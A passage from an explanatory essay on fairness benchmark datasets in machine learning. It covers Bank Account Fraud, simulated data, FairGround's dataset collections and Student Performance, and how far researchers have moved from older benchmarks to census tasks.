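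The mortgage records list the applicant's sex and race and include refused applications, which German Credit lacks. They are good for studying lenders' decisions but poorly suited to training a model to predict default, because the public files don't show whether borrowers repaid. The label is the lender's decision, so a model trained on these records learns to imitate lenders, including any discrimination. The public files also omit credit scores, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gap in approvals reflects discrimination.

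Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) built **Bank Account Fraud**, presented in *Turning the Tables*, from a real bank's records of online account applications. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They reduced the data to 30 columns, added random noise to protect the applicants, and trained a model to generate artificial records that resemble the noisy ones. From 2.5 million generated records, they selected a million so that the monthly volumes and fraud rates matched the bank's.

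This base version comes with five variants, each with a deliberate change. In one, people over 50 make up only 10% of applicants, and both age groups have the same fraud rate. In another, fraud rates differ by age for six months and are then equal for two, so the pattern in the months used to train a model differs from the pattern in the later ones. None of the three old benchmarks offers a controlled test of this kind.

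Jesus and colleagues trained 100 boosted tree models on each dataset without any fairness intervention, and set each model to flag 5% of legitimate applicants as fraudulent. On the base version, the most accurate models flagged legitimate applicants aged over 50 at more than three times the rate of younger ones. Given the group sizes in the file, that is roughly 11% of the older applicants and 3% of the younger ones. The models that did best on the base version did not always do best once the patterns changed over time.

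The task is realistic, and the harm is easy to understand because a false alarm denies someone a bank account. But the data have no column for race or sex. Jesus and colleagues also acknowledge some selective labels, since the bank had already rejected applicants who failed legal checks or didn't qualify for its credit card. They describe this screening as minimal, so selective labels are probably less of a problem here than in German Credit.

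The age column also needs care, because the age recorded on a fraudulent application may not be the applicant's. Fraudsters often steal or invent an identity, and Jesus and colleagues suggest that they may prefer to pose as older people, who get larger credit lines. This mismatch doesn't affect the false positive rate, which covers only legitimate applicants. But a gap in true positive rates means that the model catches fraudsters posing as older people at a different rate from those posing as younger people, and it is hard to see that as unfair to either group.

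The artificial records also make the data look more informative than they are. A margin of error calculated from a million generated rows measures uncertainty about the model's behaviour on artificial applicants. It doesn't include the error from the noise or the generating model, so the uncertainty about the bank's real applicants is larger.

### Simulations

In a fully simulated dataset, the researcher writes the rules that produce each person's attributes, true outcome and recorded outcome. The researcher therefore knows the true outcome, which is never available in COMPAS, and can gradually add label bias to find how much makes a method fail. A simulation also exposes nobody's personal data.

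The weakness of simulated data is that the results follow from the rules used to generate it. *Where to Intervene?* used the simulator BiasOnDemand to create 30,000 artificial people with two attributes and a yes-or-no label, in six configurations covering uneven group sizes, historical bias and measurement errors. The researchers tried different settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias. That is reasonable if the aim is to have something to correct, but the size of the starting gap then doesn't show how large such gaps are in practice. With only two attributes, the data also lacks most of the complicated relationships between columns that make real data difficult.

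Fabris and colleagues consider it an advantage of the old datasets that nobody made them up to suit a method. Researchers who design both the method and the simulation can't offer that reassurance. They could come closer by using a simulator that somebody else published, choosing the settings before running their method, and including conditions in which they expect the method to fail.

Partly simulated data are a useful compromise because the relationships between columns come from real records, while the researcher controls the one feature under study. In an earlier study, Ash and colleagues created several datasets by modifying parts of the Wisconsin data, and used them to examine how properties of the data affect fairness. The Bank Account Fraud variants follow the same idea.

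### Choosing a set of datasets

Simson and colleagues instead accept that every dataset has faults and try to improve how researchers choose among them. Their FairGround package includes eight ready-made collections drawn from its 44 datasets. Two are designed for variety in how fairness interventions perform, three contain only data with permissive licences, and three have no more than one dataset per country.

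Their algorithm uses their comparison of seven interventions in 136 scenarios to build a varied collection. It calculates how strongly the interventions' effects on accuracy and fairness correlate between scenarios. It starts with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others, then keeps adding the one that correlates least with those already chosen. One collection stops at five scenarios. Another stops at 22, because the next scenario's average correlation with the rest would no longer be negative.

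The idea is that a scenario adds little if every method performs the same on it as on the previous one. The collections also remove two arbitrary choices, because the package cleans the data in a standard way and provides fixed training and test splits. A researcher who uses a whole collection can't be accused of picking the datasets on which a new method happens to perform best.

However, low correlation can also come from noise. On a very small dataset (the smallest in FairGround has 118 rows), the results of the seven methods depend heavily on which people end up in the test set, so they will correlate weakly with results on other datasets. The selection rule can pick such a dataset because its results are noisy, even if they reveal nothing new about the methods. Requiring a minimum number of people per group, or checking that a scenario's results stay the same across random splits, would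 reduce this risk.

Putting a dataset in a collection with 21 others also doesn't fix problems in its data, such as biased labels. Most of FairGround's datasets are American. Simson and colleagues warn that their own work could encourage a benchmarking culture with a superficial idea of fairness.

Few good candidates exist, as a search for European data shows. Legast and colleagues wanted a freely available table, no more than 25 years old, about people in Europe, with an outcome that is clearly good or bad for the person. Only *Student Performance*, a dataset on pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, met all their conditions. A census dataset from the Netherlands came close, but researchers must apply for access.

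*Student Performance* is a weak benchmark. The version that Legast and colleagues used has only 649 pupils. An ordinary model was already almost fair to girls and boys by two of their three group measures, which left little for an intervention to correct. The gap by age was larger, but most pupils aged 18 or older have repeated a year. Past failure is arguably a legitimate reason to predict a lower grade, so the age gap isn't clearly unfair.

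### How far researchers have switched

In 2022, Jesus and colleagues saw no shift from the older datasets to the newer ones. The census tasks have since become more common, but the evidence comes from individual papers, not a systematic count. The clearest example is *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, from August 2026, which takes 120 of its 132 test tasks from the census data. *Where to Intervene?*, from July, uses two old datasets, Adult and COMPAS, and two new ones, census incomes from Utah and the BiasOnDemand simulations. Many other papers from 2025 and 2026 still use only the old datasets.

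Researchers can repeat old practices on new datasets. The 120 census tasks combine the five predictions with three protected attributes and eight states. For race, the paper kept only Black and white Americans, as most COMPAS papers do, although the survey covers many more groups. Each task has only about 3,500 to 12,000 people, with a fifth of them set aside for testing. The smallest test sets therefore have around 700 people, too few to estimate a gap precisely. Averaging over 120 tasks helps, but the tasks overlap, because the same person in Maine can count towards the income and commuting tasks, and towards the gaps by sex, race and age.

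The old datasets persist partly because the census data come from a single source, and the more researchers rely on the census data, the more they need a second source. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* added six other benchmarks, including Adult, to test whether its results would hold outside the census survey. That is a good reason to include other data, and the old datasets are familiar and easy to find. But Adult is a poor choice for this purpose because it is another American census survey with the same income question.

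Software can also influence which datasets researchers choose. *Where to Intervene?* relied on IBM's AI Fairness 360, whose interventions support only two outcomes and two groups, so it is convenient to use datasets already reduced to that form. The paper says it chose its datasets because fairness researchers use them widely. It kept a COMPAS table of 5,050 people, although the Wisconsin records have nearly 300 times as many rows.

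Many papers will probably keep reporting results on both old and new datasets, because adding a new one takes little work and dropping an old one may draw a complaint from a reviewer. Reviewers could change this by accepting papers without the old benchmarks and by asking authors who use them to give a reason, as Legast and colleagues recommend for any choice of data. Comparison with earlier work would be a good reason when a paper reruns an earlier experiment on the same rows, but not when it uses German Credit to compare groups by sex, since the earlier papers had those groups wrong.
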